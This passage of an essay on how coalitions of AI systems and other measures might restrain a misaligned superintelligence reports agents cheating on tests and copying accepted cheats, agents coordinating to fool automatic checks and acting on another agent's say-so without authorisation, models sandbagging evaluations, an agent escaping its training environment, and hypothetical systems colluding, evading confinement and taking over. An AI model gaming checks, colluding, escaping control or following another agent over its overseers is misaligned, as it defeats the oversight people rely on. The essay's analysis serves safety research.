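Vaid also built twelve networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, 64 planted agents were always honest, and nothing was marked as accepted. On the first problem, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11 percent to 30 percent over three rounds. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of those with none. The gap may overstate the neighbours' influence, because if cheating is easy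 on a problem, more agents would cheat and more would have cheating neighbours. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

Unlike the other models, Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But not all of its developer's models resist cheating this reliably. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats from teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

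### Falling into line without a plan

The Hugging Face agents, Vaid's agents, and the language models that kept prices high in the simulated market had no instructions to cooperate in breaking rules. AI systems can also make the same errors without communicating. Current systems can therefore end up on the same side without a secret agreement or any ability to read one another's code.

The Hugging Face agents sometimes made sacrifices for the group. Several ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances on the test, because the results would help others. Agents near the end of their runs passed on what they had learned. METR saw no sign of free-riding, the usual weakness of large human alliances.

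These sacrifices were smaller than they look, because many of the agents that made them believed the imaginary grader would fail them anyway. One wrote that its own prospects were "maybe already near zero" and called the sacrifice rational.

The group also did not have to reconcile different aims, because its members were nearly all the same model, stuck on the same kind of task and seeking the same result from the grader. METR noticed only a few explicit trades of help for help. The incident therefore does not test Yudkowsky's claim that systems with different goals would cooperate by verifying one another's promises. At least one agent trusted a signed message without checking the signature.

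The agents' aims were also short-term: they were trying to pass a test. In its searches, METR found that they often reasoned about how to fool automatic checks but rarely about how to hide from people. Activity on the board dropped once the main coordinators were gone. None of this evidence shows AI systems keeping an alliance together for months to pursue a goal they had chosen themselves.

That is somewhat reassuring, but companies are training agents for longer tasks, and the board already outlasted the agents that built it. A group can also do a lot of damage in five days without a long-term goal.

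### Winning over the defenders

The twenty systems around S would be open to the same pressures. One of the Hugging Face agents hesitated to take an action because it was unauthorised. Another agent then gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead, which it took as permission. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not good at judging whom to work with. If S can write to the systems that watch it, or pass itself off as one of them, it may not need to bargain with them or break into them.

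The coalition's own records could also help S. Suppose S sends a payment request that passes one bank's automatic check, and a shared log marks it as approved. The other banks' systems now have a working example and an apparent precedent. In Vaid's experiments, a single accepted cheat raised Luna's rate of cheating from 44 to 96 percent and another OpenAI model's from 17 to 58 percent. Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it has passed tests that the agents cannot see. Removing rejected work from the log might also help, though Vaid has not tested this.

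Honest members can reduce cheating by warning their team early. In teams where one member had cheated and nothing was marked, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one warning in the team's chat, and two did after two warnings. Most agents ignored warnings that came after the cheat had been accepted. A note that an honest agent left above its own code in the record, instead of in a message to the team, made almost no difference.

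A warning still has to reach someone who can act on it. Vaid describes a study by Paglieri and colleagues (2026) in which agents reported a cheat to the rest of their group but had no way to stop it from spreading. Members of the coalition should have a direct line to a person outside the group, and their instructions should make using it part of the job. Having a way to report is not enough by itself. Vaid's agents all had permission to stop and explain, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat did not do so.

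Using different models in the coalition should help, as Drexler would expect. A system like Claude Opus 5.5, which followed the rule when others around it did not, could avoid spreading their bad behavior and could raise the alarm. The coalition would have to test its members together to find out which ones behave this way, because how a model behaves alone is weak evidence of how it will behave in a team.

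Separating the members completely would protect them from one another's bad examples, but it would also stop them from warning one another. OpenAI and Hugging Face, for example, each held evidence the other needed. A sensible compromise would be to let members send alerts freely but hide their unfinished work, and any praise for it, from one another. S would then try to send false alerts, so a person would have to check where each alert came from before the rest of the coalition acted on it.

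## A standing alliance of AI systems against any that breaks the rules

A coalition that forms only after S misbehaves has to find members, check them and agree on a plan while S is already acting. A standing alliance would do this beforehand. Its members would promise to act together against any AI system that broke certain rules, including a fellow member.

### The Leviathan proposal

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) proposed an AI "Leviathan", in which many AI agents pool their power, with help from people, to stop any agent that tries to dominate the rest. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who argued in 1651 that people escape constant conflict by handing power to an authority strong enough to protect them all.

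Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, expects natural selection to produce agents that need stopping. Selection requires only that systems vary, that people copy them, and that some do better than others. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "never break the law". It will sometimes do better, and more companies will then copy it. Selfish agents can spread this way without anybody wanting them, and careful developers can't prevent the spread alone.

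Evolution has also produced cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, share blood with group members that failed to feed that night. But Hendrycks doubts that the same mechanisms would make AI systems cooperate with people. Returning favours makes sense only while each side has something to offer, and very capable systems could gain more from one another than from people. Animals also help their relatives, but people are more closely related to cows than to AI. These mechanisms could therefore lead AI systems to cooperate with one another but not with people.

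Hendrycks has more hope for what the anthropologist Christopher Boehm called a "reverse dominance hierarchy". Among capuchin monkeys, the strongest male eats first and mates with whichever females he chooses. People often prevent this kind of dominance by banding together against anyone who attempts it. Weapons help because a small person with a pistol can beat a large, unarmed one.

An alliance like this doesn't require generous members. Calmettes and Weiss (2017), in *The emergence of egalitarianism in a model of early human societies*, simulated individuals who all wanted to dominate and resented being dominated. As their capacity for language grew, gossip let them form coalitions against whoever was on top, and a coalition of the whole group suddenly replaced the hierarchy. *Dynamics of Alliance Formation and the Egalitarian Revolution* describes a similarly abrupt change in another model,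 where alliances formed more easily if individuals met often and their goodwill faded slowly. Neither model is about AI, but both suggest that an alliance can look hopeless shortly before it forms.

However, Drexler lists frequent contact and free communication among the conditions that make collusion easier. An alliance equipped to restrain S would also be well equipped to turn on people. Hendrycks acknowledges this danger and says collusion against humans would be catastrophic, but still thinks a group of AI systems with different goals is plausibly less risky than a single powerful one.

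To prevent collusion, Hendrycks would keep the alliance dependent on people, much as algae depend on coral for shelter and compounds they need. In return, the algae give the coral up to 90 percent of the organic material they make. But people may have little to offer advanced AI. Developers could design systems that work properly only if people are doing well, though Hendrycks expects selection to eventually favor systems that get around this.

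An alliance is also useless if one agent is stronger than all the others combined, which could easily happen if power among AI systems is as unequal as wealth is among people. And AI systems may have no equivalent of the pistol, which lets a weak person defeat a strong one, because a robust system might have few weaknesses for a weaker one to exploit.

Others have suggested similar arrangements. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann, in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, argue that if people can control the first superintelligence well enough to choose its goals, they can also stop it from taking over. The paper recommends that they spread the technology among many systems with different purposes, so that none can dominate. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats* proposes an "active shield" of sensors and robots against new weapons. Its parts would watch one another, and if one went rogue,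 the others would need enough force to stop it. Whoever deployed a shield first could use it against everyone else, and the institute has no simple answer to the fear of attack this would cause. It also admits to a "great fear" that the shield would amount to a permanent military takeover.

*Institutional AI* (2026) relies less on the members' good intentions. It argues that agents can keep whatever goals they have, as long as institutions make harmful cooperation unprofitable. This would help with agents weaker than the institution. But a penalty deters S only if somebody can impose it, so the alliance still needs to be stronger than S.

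### A narrow majority

An alliance can be stronger than S and still could lose if one member switches sides. Suppose S has 40 units of strength and the alliance has five members with 12 each. The alliance leads 60 to 40, but if one member joins S, it trails 48 to 52.

A system that changes sides shifts the balance by twice its strength, because the alliance loses that strength and S gains it. If it stays neutral instead, the alliance still leads 48 to 40. A second neutral member would put S ahead 40 to 36.

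The alliance is safer if the same strength is spread over more members. If it has twenty members of 3 units each, it loses its lead only if at least four of them join S. The table shows the chance that the alliance keeps its lead if each member has an independent 10 percent chance of joining S. In the last row, three developers trained the twenty systems, and each developer's systems have a 10 percent chance of changing sides together.

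| Alliance | Changes of side that put S ahead | Chance that the alliance keeps its lead |
|---|---|---|
| Five members with 12 units each | 1 member | 59% |
| Twenty members with 3 units each | 4 members | 87% |
| Twenty members from three developers | 1 developer's systems | 73% |

About half the benefit of having twenty members disappears if they come from only three developers. The lead would also shrink if S grew faster than the alliance.

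### Staying out and changing sides

States face similar choices. Defense Priorities' *Grand Strategy* (2024) explains that states build up their own strength or form alliances to "balance" against a rival that threatens to become overwhelmingly powerful. But each state may prefer to leave the fighting to others, which economists call free riding.

Suppose stopping S is worth 100 to each of the five systems, taking part lowers a system's payoff by 10, and any four of them can outweigh S. If the other four fight, a system gets 100 by staying out and 90 by joining. Its help changes the result only if exactly one of the others stays out.

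If each of the others has an independent 95 percent chance of taking part, there is about a 17 percent chance that exactly one stays out. By taking part, the system then gains 17 on average and loses 10, so it should join. If each of the others has a 98 percent chance, the average gain falls to about 7.5, so the system should stay out. Members that are very confident the others will take part therefore have a reason to stay out themselves.

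An alliance of AI systems might solve the free-rider problem more easily than an alliance of states. Members could hand over a share of their computing power in advance, so that staying out of a conflict would take a deliberate act. But the systems' owners would have to agree to this, and each would prefer that its competitors supply the computing power.

S can also tempt members to join it, a move political scientists call bandwagoning. If the alliance wins and divides S's 40 units equally, each member finishes with 20. S needs only one recruit to gain the lead. If they then win, S can take the other four members' 48 units and give the recruit 15 of them, leaving the recruit with 27 and S with 73.

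S can make this offer to all five members at once and honour it only for the first to accept. A member that refuses while another accepts loses everything. Even a member that would rather stay loyal might therefore change sides in case another does so first.

The recruit has to trust S to keep the bargain, because after the victory S would be nearly three times as strong as the recruit and nobody would be left to enforce the terms. The recruit should refuse unless S will still need it, or unless it can verify S's intentions, as Yudkowsky expects very advanced systems to be able to do. The alliance could discourage such deals by requiring members to report every offer they receive and rewarding the first to report.

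### Napoleon and Cortés

European states took more than twenty years to defeat France. Between 1792 and 1815 they formed six or seven coalitions, depending on how one counts, and most of these fell apart. Prussia made a separate peace in 1795. Ten years later it stayed out of another war against France, and Napoleon offered it Hanover. Russia became his ally in 1807. When he invaded Russia in 1812, Austria and Prussia sent troops to help him.

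*Balancing, Stability, and War* (Rosecrance and Lo, 1996) argues that Napoleon threatened the international system as much as the Soviet Union later did, but that states balanced only against the Soviet Union. Other scholars dispute this, and the title of one article, *Long-term bandwagoning and short-term balancing* (2001), describes a mixture of siding with the threatening power (bandwagoning) and opposing it (balancing). On either account, a common threat did not reliably unite the states it endangered.

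The coalition of 1813 defeated Napoleon after he had lost most of his army in Russia. Its commanders also countered his superior generalship with the Trachenberg plan, under which an allied army that met Napoleon himself would retreat while the others attacked his marshals. A coalition against S could similarly avoid the contests S is best at and target its suppliers, human helpers and rented computers.

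In March 1814 the four main allies promised not to make a separate peace. When Napoleon returned from exile a year later, the alliance this time already existed, and it defeated him in less than four months. He was much weaker by then, but the contrast with the previous two decades still supports Hendrycks's advice to build an alliance early.

In Mexico, by contrast, a small force won by recruiting its enemy's neighbours. Hernán Cortés landed in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. The Aztec Empire had millions of subjects, many of whom resented paying it tribute, and the independent state of Tlaxcala had been fighting it for decades. The Tlaxcalans fought the Spaniards at first and then joined them. When Cortés besieged the Aztec capital in 1521, he had fewer than 1,000 Spaniards but tens of thousands of local allies. Historians now give these allies much more credit than older accounts did. Smallpox,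 which arrived with the Europeans, also killed a large part of the capital's population.

The Tlaxcalans had good reasons to join Cortés. They saw the Aztecs as the dominant power and wanted to balance against them. They could not easily have known that Spain would come to rule both peoples. The operators of one of the twenty systems could make the same mistake if S offered to help them against a business rival or a hostile state. Members of an alliance against S need to agree on who the main threat is, which is difficult while S is still small or useful.

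In Europe, balancing against the strongest state has tended to work over the long run. *Lost in transition* (Lebow and Valentino, 2009) concludes that no state has run the European or international system for its own benefit, at the expense of the other major powers, for any extended period. But balancing failed in ancient China, where the state of Qin had conquered all six of its main rivals by 221 BC, one after another, even though they had repeatedly allied against it.

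The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Napoleon's opponents understood what he was doing and copied French methods, whereas S's opponents might not understand its plan or how it worked. Austria lost four wars against France and survived to fight a fifth, but S might leave nobody able to try again. Napoleon's reluctant allies deserted him once he looked weak, and Saxon troops changed sides during the battle of Leipzig. If S captured one of the twenty systems, it could retrain the system or run copies of itself on the same computers, so it would not have to rely on a reluctant ally.

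The coalition has an advantage over an alliance between kings, because the people who run the weaker systems can switch off any that change sides, if they notice in time and still control the machines.

### What people gain if the alliance wins

If the alliance's members are also misaligned, their victory may do little for people. Carlsmith considers the human position tenuous when nearly all the most capable systems seek power against people's wishes and also drive most scientific and economic growth, even if those systems compete with one another. Defeating S would leave both conditions in place.

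A student dissertation by Wu (2022), *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, gives the opposing view. One AI system might prevent another from exterminating people because it expected its rival to gain more from their extinction. Powerful systems might also deal with one another first, which would give people time to recover some strength. And people could side with whichever systems supported them, even if those systems were not fully aligned. People would have none of these opportunities under a single dominant AI.

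Rivalry sometimes protects bystanders. The demilitarised zone between North and South Korea has become a refuge for wildlife because neither side can use the land. But the animals had no part in arranging this protection, and they would lose it if either side won. Rivals can also badly harm bystanders while they fight.

People would have more influence if the two sides were nearly equal. Suppose S's side has 48 units of strength, its opponents have 47, and people directly control 5. Whichever side people join has the majority, so both sides have a reason to offer good terms. If S's side has 35 and its opponents have 60, neither side needs people. People should therefore settle the terms while the alliance still needs their help.

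Tlaxcala did reasonably well by this standard. It obtained privileges from the Spanish crown, including a degree of self-government, and Spain kept using Tlaxcalan soldiers and settlers in later campaigns. But its people were still Spanish subjects, and epidemics killed most of them over the following century.

*Against Coercion* (2026) would make such terms the basis of AI safety. It argues that trying to control advanced AI by force leads to systems that only pretend to be aligned and eventually take over. It proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" in which people and AI systems cooperate for mutual benefit. Hendrycks, by contrast, advises against giving AI systems any rights for several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to influence which systems survive. A contract could work only if each side stood to gain from it and could hold the other to it.

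### What a superintelligence might want from people

In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, the economist Thompson (2026) argues that even a superintelligence that cares nothing for people might have reasons not to ruin them. He examines this in four models. In each, a superintelligence wants to make paperclips and needs zinc, which people own.

In the most favourable model, people can still punish the superintelligence, for example by limiting its electricity. The superintelligence chooses whether to buy the zinc or steal it, and people then choose whether to respond. It would gain most by stealing unpunished, but would rather buy than steal and be punished. People respond only if they would lose less by responding than by accepting the theft. Suppose they would lose 50 by accepting it. If they would lose 20 by responding, their threat is credible and the superintelligence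 buys, but if they would lose 80, it steals. A standing alliance could make the threat more credible by sharing the loss from responding among its members.

Next, Thompson supposes that the superintelligence is too strong for people to punish but has equally strong rivals. Each can rob the people in its own area but not the other superintelligences. If one takes everything, people move some of their production to a rival that takes less. The superintelligence can avoid this by "skimming", which means taking little enough that people stay.

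Suppose taking everything yields 100 this year and 20 in each later year, while skimming yields 60 every year. If δ is the value the superintelligence puts on a unit next year compared with a unit now, skimming pays when

60 / (1 − δ) ≥ 100 + 20δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. A superintelligence that cares at least half as much about next year as about this year leaves people with something. The rivals restrain one another without fighting, but only if people really can move and the rivals don't agree to divide them up.

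Even if people have no rival system to turn to, Thompson expects a patient superintelligence to tax them rather than take everything, because it depends on their future output. He takes this idea from the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that a secure ruler has an "encompassing interest" in the prosperity of the ruled. The calculation is the same as with rivals, except that output falls after a theft because people have lost their reason to produce. Thompson thinks a superintelligence would probably be patient, since software has no natural lifespan. He warns that training AI to care only about the near future, which some researchers recommend for safety, could make a very powerful system more destructive.

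In the bleakest model, the superintelligence has only one chance to deal with people, so it has no interest in what they produce later. People first decide how much to make. The superintelligence would steal any surplus, so they make only enough to live on, which leaves little worth stealing. It can then ignore them or pay them in advance to make zinc.

Suppose the superintelligence values zinc now at 10 and looking elsewhere at 6. It pays in advance if it values later zinc at least 60 percent as much as zinc now. Thompson based this model on Peter Leeson's account of trade with bandits in precolonial west central Africa. But the model does not let the superintelligence force people to work by threatening them, which a real one could presumably do.

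Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if people cannot punish the superintelligence, they cannot leave, and it cares little about the future.

The models without punishment also assume that human work is worth preserving. Thompson defends this assumption using comparative advantage. Even if a superintelligence were better than people at making zinc, it might gain more by leaving that work to them and using its computing power for something more valuable. Hendrycks instead expects that AI systems far more capable than people would benefit little from working with them.

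Comparative advantage means that both sides can gain from trade, but it does not guarantee that the stronger side will leave the weaker one its land and energy. If the superintelligence could replace people with machines that produced more from the same resources, it might lose little income by taking everything. The table shows how this changes the earlier example, in which the superintelligence gets 100 by taking everything this year or 60 every year by skimming.

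| Yearly income after taking everything | How much it must value next year, compared with this year, to spare people |
|---|---|
| 0 | At least 40% |
| 20 | At least 50% |
| 40 | At least 67% |
| 50 | At least 80% |
| 60 or more | It never spares them |

If a superintelligence would earn more than 60 a year after taking everything, patience makes it more dangerous, because it gains from replacing people in every later year. People may be worth sparing when a superintelligence first appears, but not once it has built enough robots.

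Thompson also considers a superintelligence that wants nothing from people but harms them as a side effect, for instance through pollution. He suggests that people might offer it something in exchange for stopping. The less it needed from them, the harder it would be to find something it wanted.

Thompson's standard for avoiding catastrophe is much less demanding than Carlsmith's. He accepts that a superintelligence with no rivals might enslave people, and argues that a patient one would give them food, healthcare and education if this made them more productive. People would survive but permanently lose control of their future, which is what Carlsmith means by catastrophe.

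## How a coalition compares with other ways of controlling advanced AI

A coalition could defeat S and still leave people with little say in what happens next, so it matters whether another method would serve them better. The main alternatives are to give S the right goals, confine it, use a predictor without goals to block its dangerous actions, build one guardian that dominates every other system, threaten to sabotage reckless projects, or agree not to build anything like S yet.

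### Alignment

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its makers and users intend. Developers do much of this through training, rewarding the behaviour they want so that the system produces more of it. If this had worked on S, S would aim for medicines that cure people, and nobody would need twenty other systems to restrain it.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways training can go wrong. Makers may reward the wrong thing, as S's makers did when they rewarded test scores. They may also reward the right thing and still get a system with a different goal, because that goal happened to produce the same behaviour in training. If every medicine that passed the tests in training also worked, a system whose goal was to cure patients would behave identically to one whose goal was to pass tests, until a medicine passed without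 helping patients. Trainers can see what a system does, but Rendall and colleagues point out that they mostly can't see why it does it.

A coalition has to keep up with the superintelligence it guards, but a superintelligence with the right goals would stay safe however far ahead it got. The difficulty is confirming that its goals are right, which gets harder as the capability gap widens. OpenAI's leaders doubt that even success at this would be enough, writing that "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted by Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

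Nobody in charge of a leading laboratory seems to think alignment is nearly solved. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that laboratories had not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up "at maximum speed for much longer" (Mink, *OpenAI’s chief scientist calls for an AI slowdown*). Fortune (2026) reported that many safety experts also fear alignment will not keep pace once AI designs its own successors. Others hope that AI will find new alignment methods itself.

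Aligning S would remove the need for a coalition against S, unless S's owners were dangerous, but a coalition might still be needed against a system that a less careful company built a year later. A coalition also needs some alignment, because it depends on its members reporting what they find. Aligning the twenty weaker systems is a smaller task than aligning S. People can check them better because they are closer to human ability, and each needs only to do a limited job honestly.

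### Confinement

S's makers could instead accept that they don't know S's goals and keep it away from anything it could use. They might run it on computers with no outside connection and let it communicate only through a few staff. Bengio and colleagues add that developers can limit a system's knowledge, the actions it can take and how far ahead it can plan. For instance, S might design one experiment at a time instead of a two-year programme.

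Confinement works only if S has no way out through the software, the staff or its own answers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that people could no more contain an AI that had been through an intelligence explosion than a group of three-year-olds could contain an adult. This comparison is slightly unfair to confinement, because three-year-olds could hold an adult who was already in a locked vault. The lock works regardless of how clever they are. But S's makers want answers from it every day, and each answer gives S a chance to influence them.

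Rendall and colleagues call it a fallacy that people can simply switch off a superintelligence, because it could copy itself elsewhere, persuade people to leave it running, or break into critical systems to gain bargaining power. They also quote Lukas Gloor's suggestion that it could send its code, with instructions, to foreign governments that had little to lose. A government that accepted would make much the same choice as the Tlaxcalans did when they joined Cortés.

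Systems well short of superintelligence have already escaped confinement. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped a training environment meant to isolate it. The company was at least able to stop and investigate.

Confinement and a coalition work fairly well together. Confinement delays S and keeps it on machines that the engineers can switch off, and the fourteen systems outside the company give people another chance to catch it if it gets out. But the more completely S's makers isolate it, the less the outside systems can learn about its behaviour, so they might not recognise its work when they saw it.

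### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio warned LeCun and Zador in 2019 that defensive robots might themselves be misaligned. He and his colleagues now propose a guard with no goals, which they call Scientist AI. Its world model produces theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train Scientist AI to explain what happens in the world, including what people and other AI systems do, but not to bring anything about.

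As a guardrail, it would check each action before an agent took it. Suppose S asks to order more computers. The guardrail estimates the probability that the order would lead to various harms, such as S ending up on machines its company doesn't control. If the estimate is 4 percent and people have set a limit of 0.1 percent, the guardrail blocks the order.

Bengio and colleagues propose several ways to keep a forecasting AI from developing goals. A forecaster could in principle steer events through its forecasts, as when a prediction about an election changes how people vote. They would therefore have it make predictions about an imagined world in which it does not exist or has no influence. They also argue that its training has a single best solution, so more computing power should bring it closer to the correct probabilities. Current systems, by contrast, appear to become more prone to deception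 as developers train them with more computing power.

The limit on risk has to be far stricter than it first appears. If S takes 10,000 actions a day and each carries a one in a million chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster within a year is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^3,650,000

or about 97 percent. To hold the yearly risk to 1 percent, the guardrail would have to block anything with more than about a one in 360 million chance, assuming that every action came right up to the limit. The guardrail would also have to judge whole plans, since each step of a dangerous one can look harmless.

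The predictor would also have to understand what S was doing. If S found a way to cause harm that the predictor's theories did not cover, its risk estimate could be too low. Bengio and colleagues want the system to recognise when it is uncertain, which would help, but a guardrail that blocked everything unfamiliar would also block most new medicine. People could also undo the predictor's main advantage by asking it which of a million plans would most probably make them rich, and then carrying out that plan.

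Scientist AI was still a research plan in the 2025 paper, but if it can be built, it would make an excellent member of a coalition. Yudkowsky's paperclip and staple machines collude because each can offer the other part of the universe, but a reviewer with no goals has no reason to accept such an offer. Scientist AI could not replace the coalition, because it protects people only from agents whose owners install it.

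### A single dominant guardian

Someone could also try to build the first superintelligence, give it good goals and have it prevent anyone from building a dangerous one. This guardian would be like LeCun's hunter, but with permanent control over everything else. If it worked, it would probably protect people more completely than any other method here, because the guardian could stop every later S from becoming dangerous.

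To do that, a guardian would have to be stronger than all other systems combined. The twenty weaker systems then couldn't remove it if it went wrong, so a mistake in its goals would be permanent. Using a guardian instead of a coalition therefore also rules out a coalition as a backup.

The makers of a guardian AI would need extraordinary confidence in their work. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that before the first atomic test, some scientists feared the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The physicist Arthur Compton put the highest acceptable risk at three in a million, and calculations suggested that the real risk was lower. A 1 percent chance that the guardian had the wrong goals would be more than 3,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues expect governments in a race to accept worse odds than that if the alternative is losing to a rival.

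Other countries would also have to let the project finish. A commission that advises the US Congress has proposed an American project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues criticise the proposal, imagining a desert compound that is visible to satellites, open to attack and staffed partly by Chinese citizens. They doubt that China would wait quietly for the result. An international project might be less alarming, but they note that policymakers have shown less interest in one.

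### Deterrence between states

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a form of deterrence called "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction that discouraged nuclear powers from attacking each other. If any state made a bid for dominance through AI, its rivals would disable the project. Every state would know this, so none would try. The rivals would have reason to act whether or not the project stayed under control, because they would be in danger either way.

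A state first spies on a rival to learn what it is building and where. If the project looks dangerous, the state can sabotage it covertly, so that training goes badly for no clear reason. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium-enrichment equipment, as the model for this. If covert action fails, the state can move to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical attacks, and in the worst case to threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical attacks are probably unnecessary. They also think MAIM already describes the position of the leading AI powers, although the states have to recognise this for the threat to deter anyone.

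One objection is that rivals may not see the danger, since AI is hard to count and, as Rendall and colleagues add, measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues answer that most AI companies are easy to spy on, and that a state can threaten sabotage to demand inspections. They suggest that AI systems might eventually do these inspections, reading a project's code on site and reporting only whether the project broke the rules. Weaker AI systems would then do for governments roughly what the coalition's reviewers do for S's makers.

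Recent evidence supports the critics on this point. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 calculations, far below outside estimates. Spies may have had more accurate estimates than the public. But a government that judged projects by the size of their data centres would have misjudged what a given amount of computing power could achieve.

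Timing is an even harder problem. Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that if AI made research ten times as fast, a decade of progress would fit into a year. At that speed, a rival that took six weeks to notice and respond would have allowed more than a year's worth of progress. They reply that states will act before a project nears completion, and that the project can't protect itself in the meantime. Building a large data centre underground would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one, push the total cost to several hundred billion dollars and leave it open to sabotage throughout construction. This is a good answer to the worry that a project might protect itself by building underground, but it is less help with one that succeeds by improving software in an already known data centre.

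Deterrence also carries a risk of war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless, but say either might take the risk if an intelligence explosion were plainly under way. The threat of attack could therefore be too weak to deter anyone early on and terrifying later. To reduce the danger, Hendrycks and colleagues would have states make clear in advance how they would respond to particular acts, build data centres far from cities, improve cyberattacks so that missiles aren't needed, and leave ordinary AI services alone.

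A historical example they cite gives some grounds for doubt. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It didn't do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

Hendrycks and colleagues stress that a project can expect trouble if *any* rival considers it too dangerous. That makes detection more likely, just as a coalition benefits from needing only one honest reviewer. If three rivals each had an independent 50 percent chance of spotting a dangerous project, the chance that at least one did would be 88 percent. But it also makes mistaken attacks more likely. If each rival also had an independent 2 percent chance every year of attacking a harmless project by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be 45 percent.

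MAIM would help a coalition mainly by delaying S. It deters governments, which fear losing their projects, but it is much less useful once S is running. S might act sooner if it expected an attack. Rendall and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which people and an AI each have a reason to strike first even though both would rather cooperate. Hendrycks and colleagues don't intend the standoff to last for decades, and see it as a way to gain time for inspections and agreements.

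### Agreed limits or a halt

AI companies could also agree to stop before they reach something like S. OpenAI moved a long way towards this position during 2026. In June it called for an international body that could slow development when necessary (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*), and it has since promised to work with other laboratories on shared standards, with or without government support.

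On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, set out two principles. The first is that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that these limits can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow. The second is that a company should have to show that it has adequate safeguards before it passes each limit. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents this as a reason to place limits on AI while continuing to build it. Constantin notes that the proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

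Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity as a common measure, an idea that Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. It measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, as Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains. If the model gives the correct pieces probabilities p₁ to p_N, its loss is

L = −(ln p₁ + … + ln p_N) / N

and its perplexity is e^L. A model that gave every correct piece a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10, as if it were always guessing among ten equally likely options. Lower is better.

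Pachocki published OpenAI's scores, although this let competitors see where the company stood. The blogger thezvi (2026) thanked the company for publishing them in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* and thought perplexity was a good candidate for one measure among several.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He called Pachocki's article a valuable contribution, published Anthropic's scores in return and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

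Most importantly, companies measure loss after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text but before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and write code. Kaplan compared several OpenAI models using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of a finished model's ability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
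| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Loss figures are also hard to compare between companies, because each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units.

Kaplan sees other drawbacks to a limit, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网. He thinks a company could train a model so that its loss looked worse without making it weaker, at almost no cost. He also expects that a company that could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. Anthropic has evidence that flaws in its reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some recent incidents.

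Kaplan would also track how capable finished models are, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He wants outside auditors to work inside the companies and confirm the figures. These measures suit S much better than perplexity does, because S is dangerous for what it can do and hide, and its makers could discover both only by testing the finished system. But UK AISI's finding that new models often suspect they are being tested applies here too, and a model that did badly on purpose would seem to be below the limit.

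Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated that open models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open models overall. If that is right, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading companies' private models, or to a world in which they had no other way to improve.

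Even a cap that only halved growth would give a coalition much more time. In the earlier calculation, a company that doubled in strength every three months overtook a world 20 times as strong in 1.4 years. If the cap halved the company's growth while the rest of the world, still below the cap, kept its old pace, overtaking would take 4.3 years. If the cap halved everyone's growth, it would take 2.9 years.

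The obvious weakness of a halt is that it is hard to enforce. Hendrycks and colleagues dismiss a voluntary halt because militaries want the same dangerous abilities that are supposed to trigger it, and because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret. Their criticism is fair, but it is weaker against a treaty backed by inspections and the kind of threats they propose. Companies have also slowed down on their own. OpenAI says its pause in September came "at a real competitive cost". In late November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by six weeks, but neither example shows that a company would accept falling behind permanently.

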